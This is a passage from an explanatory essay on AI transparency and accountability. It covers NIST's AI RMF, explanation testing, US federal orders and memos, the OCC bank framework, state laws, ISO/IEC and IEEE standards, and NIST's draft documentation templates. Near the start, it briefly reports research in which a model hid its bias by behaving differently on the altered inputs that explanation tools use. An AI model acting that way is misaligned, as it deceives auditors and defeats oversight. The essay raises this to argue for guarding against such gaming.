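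They describe several ways to test it. One is to check whether a simplified model, built to explain the real model, reproduces the real model's outputs. Another is to change the features that the explanation calls important and see whether the output changes. For example, the lender could rerun the refused application without the debts. Under the additive model, the score would rise by 45 points, as the explanation implies. Under the "either" model, the score would not change, and the lender would learn that the −27.5 on its list did not reliably indicate the effect of removing the debts.

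A dishonest developer can defeat such tests. Phillips and colleagues report research in which a model's bias on real cases was hidden because the model behaved differently on the slightly altered inputs that explanation tools use. NIST therefore tells organisations to guard against attempts to game explanations.

NIST also recommends inherently explainable models, such as decision trees, where they are available. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued for using them in high-stakes decisions and denies that this must reduce accuracy. Lenders seem unconvinced, and according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), complex models outperform simple ones at credit scoring by a margin that institutions are unwilling to give up. Some researchers now propose that language models turn lists of contributions into prose for applicants. The paper warns that fluency makes an ungrounded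 reason more persuasive than the correct one, which is a good reason to test the prose as well as the list.

### Whether accountability needs explanations too

NIST writes in its notes on MEASURE 2.8 that recourse processes are "typically enabled" by lower-level work on explainability and interpretability. If so, the framework's statement that "accountability presupposes transparency" is incomplete, at least when accountability includes giving individuals recourse, because that typically depends on explainability and interpretability too.

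*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a case in which a correct explanation can mislead. A family applies for public housing in the United States, but its assets exceed the limit and it also owns a suitable home. Under the regulations, either fact alone bars the family, so this is a real example of the "either" model. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high. If the family reduces them and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

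The study covered 141,750 explanations from 20 language models across seven sets of rules. Of these, 17,859 were for refusals that had several reasons and stated at least one true reason in full. In 37% of that group, the person would still have been refused whatever she changed about the facts cited. The strongest commercial models did much better, giving usable explanations for 92% to 99% of such refusals. Checking whether the stated reasons were true hardly helped to find the failures, but asking a strong model whether acting on the explanation would work did help. A faithful explanation may therefore not help an applicant get a different result, and an organisation that takes recourse seriously would have to test separately whether acting on the explanation would work.

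Arunkumar V studied people who want to know what to change. Someone refused a loan by mistake instead wants the lender to correct the error, and seeing the figures it used may be enough for that. An ombudsman reviewing the lender as a whole may not need to know how its program works either. If records showed that the program refused thousands of people who later repaid similar loans elsewhere, the ombudsman could demand that the lender stop using it.

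A company can be held accountable for a model even if it cannot explain the model's decisions. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, calls such unexplained decisions an "accountability gap" and describes a fraud-detection model with 98.46% accuracy. Auditors asked the company to explain one refused transaction. By Pathak's measure, 23% of the model's decisions lacked an adequate explanation on the day of the audit. The auditors could still ask why people at the company had chosen to rely on such a model.

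## How US policy and standards bodies use the words

US federal policy listed "transparent" and "accountable" as separate principles before NIST combined them into one characteristic. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, sets nine principles for federal agencies that use AI outside defence and intelligence. The two words appear under separate principles, as do "understandable" and "responsible and traceable". The order applies both "transparent" and "accountable" to agencies rather than to AI systems.

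### Orders and memoranda for federal agencies

Under the order (Federal Register, 2020), a transparent agency discloses relevant information about its use of AI to "appropriate stakeholders, including the Congress and the public", as far as is practicable and lawful. An accountable agency puts safeguards in place, enforces them, audits its own compliance and trains its staff. The order specifies who should receive the information, but not whom the agency answers to for its safeguards. It lists clear human roles, which most people would count as part of accountability, under "responsible and traceable".

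The order also required agencies to list their uses of AI every year, publish the lists where they could, and correct or retire any system that broke the principles. But a closing clause denies everyone else a right to enforce these duties in court, so a family whose benefits stopped because of a faulty program could not sue under the order.

Trump's 2020 order appears to be still in force. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that he revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI at the start of his second term. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists the 2020 order among the policies that operate alongside the latest procurement rules. The 2020 order also has some support in statute. According to a note to the US Code that CustomsMobile reprints, the director of the Office of Management and Budget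 (OMB), the White House budget office, must consider the order's principles when writing guidance on AI, but does not have to follow them.

OMB's memoranda turn such principles into procedures, which is why Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls them "intermediate instruments". Memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, covers agencies' own use of AI. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, each agency must write an AI strategy, appoint a chief AI officer and manage the risks of "high-impact" applications, broadly those that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. For these applications, the memorandum also requires agencies to give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Neither the 2020 order nor section 3.4 of the AI RMF contains such a duty to a particular person. If an application does not meet the minimum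 practices and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it, but the memorandum sets no penalty for the official who approved it.

Memorandum M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets rules for buying large language models under a July 2025 executive order, which requires models the government buys to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must obtain enough information from a vendor to judge whether its model complies. They are to request an acceptable use policy, model, system or data cards, resources for users and a way for users to send feedback, but should avoid making vendors reveal model weights. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, the rules took effect on 11 March 2026 and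 will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends them.

Here a vendor owes information to the agency buying its model, but the public need not see any of it. The July 2025 order tells agencies to write contracts under which a vendor that fails to comply, and does not fix the problem in time, can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. This is closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than anything in the AI RMF, because the vendor must satisfy a particular agency and may be penalized if it fails. However, the requirements cover only the two principles, and the agency may learn little from the vendor. Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts.

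### The bank supervisor's framework

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also separates the words. On 4 November 2026 it issued *Super Intelligence*, a bulletin announcing a framework for the examiners who assess how banks use AI, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence".

The framework has 16 components under six headings. OCC places "Governance & Accountability" and "Reporting & Transparency" under Oversight, which establishes who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. It places "Documentation & Auditability" under Assurance, alongside testing and internal audit, because documentation and auditability are meant to provide evidence that controls work. NIST's Playbook puts much of this material under MEASURE 2.8.

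Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's accountability and transparency components. Under accountability, a bank's board and senior managers may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, and give someone the authority to approve a system at important stages. Transparency mostly means reporting inside the bank, which may cover important uses, their owners, incidents, exceptions to controls and compensation for customers. Customers get only the notices that other laws and contracts already require. A bank could do all of this internal reporting and still not be transparent, by NIST's definition, to a borrower it turned down.

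Section 3.4 leaves open what it means to adjust practices in proportion to the stakes, but the OCC offers some help. It suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

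Morrison Foerster points out that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards, and its suggestions to banks are full of "may" and "could". But a bank examiner can ask questions that a bank would be unwise to ignore, so the framework will probably influence banks more than its wording suggests. The OCC also discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that "a human", whom it does not identify, reviewed, edited and approved it.

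### How a voluntary framework gains legal effect

Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 gave the AI RMF legal effect without requiring anyone to follow it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that the act recognised the AI RMF, along with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the accused company has to prove. A company could ignore the framework without breaking the law, but it could not then have used the framework in its defence if the state's attorney general accused it of violating the act. Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, which removed the original defence.

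Texas has a similar provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, which took effect in January 2026. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it otherwise substantially complies with NIST's profile of the AI RMF for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. The act treats transparency separately, as a state agency's duty to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system, even if this is obvious. The attorney general enforces the act and can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data and known limitations.

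Such a defence partly supplies what section 3.4 lacks, because the company must answer to the attorney general and could face a penalty. The company also has a reason to keep records, since it must show what it did. But the law also inherits the framework's weaknesses. If a company had met only the mild terms of MEASURE 2.8 on transparency and accountability, a court would have to decide whether that was substantial compliance with the whole framework.

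When a statute refers to the latest version of a NIST framework, as the Texas act does, NIST can change the terms of a legal defence by publishing a revision, without a vote in the legislature.

### Definitions from ISO and IEEE

International standards bodies define both words, including accountability, which NIST left undefined. ISO/IEC 22989, the AI terminology standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines accountability as being answerable for actions, decisions and performance. A note adds that one person or entity is accountable to another, by particular means and according to particular criteria. This is close to Bovens's actor and forum, but it does not mention consequences.

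ISO/IEC 22989 also defines transparency twice. An organisation is transparent if it communicates appropriate activities and decisions to relevant stakeholders in a way they can understand. A system is transparent if relevant stakeholders can get appropriate information about it. NIST's single definition covers only the system and its outputs.

ISO/IEC TS 5723, a trustworthiness vocabulary that NIST used elsewhere in the AI RMF, links the two words more closely. One of its definitions describes a transparent system as one that implies "openness and accountability", and its definition of accountability in governance includes disclosing results transparently. If each word is part of the other's meaning, NIST's claim that accountability presupposes transparency is true by definition.

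The engineering association IEEE took a more practical approach in its standard IEEE 7001, which sets testable levels of transparency. The levels run from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. At level 3 on the user scale, a person can ask the system why it just did something. At level 4, the person can also ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The supply robot in the earthquake story had at least the main ability that level 3 requires, because it explained its delay when its operator asked.

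| Text | Transparency | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to people interacting with it | No definition |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Appropriate information for relevant stakeholders, defined separately for organisations and systems | Being answerable, to another person or entity, for actions, decisions and performance |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Clear and open presentation of information; for systems, a property implying openness and accountability | For systems, tracing actions to one entity; in governance, accounting for activities, accepting responsibility and disclosing results |
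| IEEE 7001 | Honest, relevant information in a form meaningful to the recipient, on scales from 0 to 5 | No scale |

The separate scales make precise NIST's idea that appropriate information depends on the recipient. A delivery robot might keep excellent logs for investigators but provide no information to passers-by, and its IEEE 7001 ratings would show both. The standard doesn't specify what level a given robot should reach, so a buyer or regulator would have to choose one and require it.

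ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system. It gives developers and their audiences common names for this information and relates it to the aims of different stakeholders. The standard can help people agree on what to disclose, but it does not decide how much a company must disclose.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations rather than individual AI systems. It requires a company to set up a management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and continual improvement. Its annex groups 38 controls under nine objectives. One is to establish accountability within the organisation, and another covers information for users and other interested parties, so this standard also treats accountability and transparency separately.

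Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. Dhiman reports that accredited bodies carry it out and that a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The auditor can therefore question the company and withhold the certificate, a mechanism that the AI RMF lacks. But the auditor examines how the company manages AI, so a certified lender may still refuse people who should get loans, and borrowers cannot learn from the certificate why they were refused.

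### NIST's templates for public documentation

NIST's most detailed recent work on transparency is a July 2026 draft standard, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1), by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026). It sets out what a company should publish about a dataset or a model. It is the first document from NIST's "zero drafts" pilot, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). In the pilot, NIST writes a thorough first version of a standard and then hands it to a standards organisation.

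The dataset template has seven main fields and the model template has eight. The model fields cover identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Identity is required, governance is recommended and the other six are optional, so a page that only identified the model would conform.

A company can instead claim conformity to a more demanding "default profile". For a commercial model, even this profile requires little beyond a short description identifying the model, a version number for the document and the licence terms. The company must also give the planned retirement date, if there is one. The fields on training, evaluation and governance are only recommended, so a company can leave them all blank and still truthfully claim conformity. Anyone reading such a claim should therefore check which fields the company filled in.

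The profile is stricter about data than about models in one respect. If people have publicly traced harm to a dataset, or to one like it, the dataset's provider must include an analysis of risks and impacts. If they have traced harm to a model, the draft only recommends the same analysis, and it does not explain the difference.

Several of the draft's fields could help someone hold a company to account. The default profile recommends naming the developer, giving a point of contact if outsiders can use the model, and including incident reports if the model is already in use. Fields for outside evaluations and the company's own review processes are optional. The draft acknowledges that contact points and other means of redress can be important to some readers, though listing a contact does not oblige anyone to reply.

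Amironesei and Dunietz also revise the account of transparency in section 3.4. They call transparency an "intermediate effect" that influences other outcomes. For instance, a buyer may learn from a company's description of how it trained a model that the model is unsuitable. The documentation provides transparency, which helps the buyer make a better decision. This account revives the view in NIST's 2021 draft that transparency is a means to something else, a view that is easier to defend than the claim that accountability presupposes transparency.

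Accountability and trust are among the outcomes, and the draft treats each as a variable that can turn out high, low or in between. It says both depend on the published document and on the work of producing it. More thorough records usually make decisions easier to trace to a person, and writing them can lead staff to examine one another's decisions and notice departures from company policy.

But the draft overstates the role of disclosure when it says that the degree of accountability "is determined largely by" the scope, detail and accuracy of what a company publishes. If two companies publish identical documents about similar models but a regulator can fine only one of them, that company is more accountable. The draft describes only one part of accountability, which is how well outsiders can examine a company's decisions. It does not require that anyone be able to demand a justification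 or impose a consequence.

The draft treats trust more carefully than section 3.4, which says only that transparency increases confidence. The draft acknowledges that trust may be very low after a company publishes its documents, and that inappropriate disclosures can reduce it. It adds that people may trust a model more because they know its developer kept records, even if they never see them. This prediction is plausible. If it is right, a company might gain trust by keeping records without disclosing any of them, and outsiders could not tell whether it deserved that trust.

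### Models without their systems

The draft covers datasets and models but not whole AI systems. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. It excludes the filters that many companies place around a language model to block harmful output, along with other steps that process the output.

The lender in the earlier example could document its scoring model thoroughly under the NIST draft without mentioning the separate threshold that the borrower missed, the letter that told her why she was refused, or the employee who could overturn the decision.

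When NIST circulated an earlier outline, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil society group, asked it to acknowledge the importance of system-level documentation and say that future work would cover it. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that CDT argued many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems.

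NIST partly agreed. The July draft leaves systems to "future work", saying that documentation practices at that level are less mature and that there is too little literature on which to base a standard. It adds that NIST has found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. The second reason is stronger, because a standard that covered filters but not thresholds would be arbitrary. The first is harder to reconcile with the frameworks that CDT found and with ISO/IEC 12792, which covers the transparency of AI systems. NIST might reply that a list of relevant information falls well short of a template that companies can fill in consistently. It has asked reviewers how it could widen the scope without covering entire systems.

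The July text matches some of CDT's other requests. CDT wanted NIST to distinguish between data used for initial training, later fine-tuning and evaluation, and the default profile has fields for the stage at which a developer used each dataset. CDT also wanted "robustness" to cover both hostile attacks and changed conditions, and the profile now mentions both.

By contrast, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for less prescriptive language in its comments on the outline, though it praised the flexible model template (Richards, 2025). The Chamber wanted NIST to drop three items it considered potentially sensitive: the types of algorithm, the number of parameters and the training settings. It also warned that detailed documentation of training data could breach licences and expose companies to lawsuits. All three items remain in the July draft, but a company may omit them.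 Where a developer cannot disclose a training dataset, the draft asks it to describe the characteristics that readers are likely to need, but only as far as this suits the dataset provider's objectives. A company worried about litigation could rely heavily on that exception.

The comment period ended on 16 September 2026, and NIST describes the next revision as "possibly final". NIST will then submit the document to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If INCITS/AI proposes it and the subcommittee accepts, other countries' delegates can rewrite it, and NIST expects to be "one voice among many". Any resulting standard would be voluntary, and companies would have to meet the draft's "shall" requirements only if they claim conformity. A procurement contract or a state law could later cite the standard, as Colorado and Texas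 cited NIST's earlier work, which would make the choice of compulsory fields much more important.
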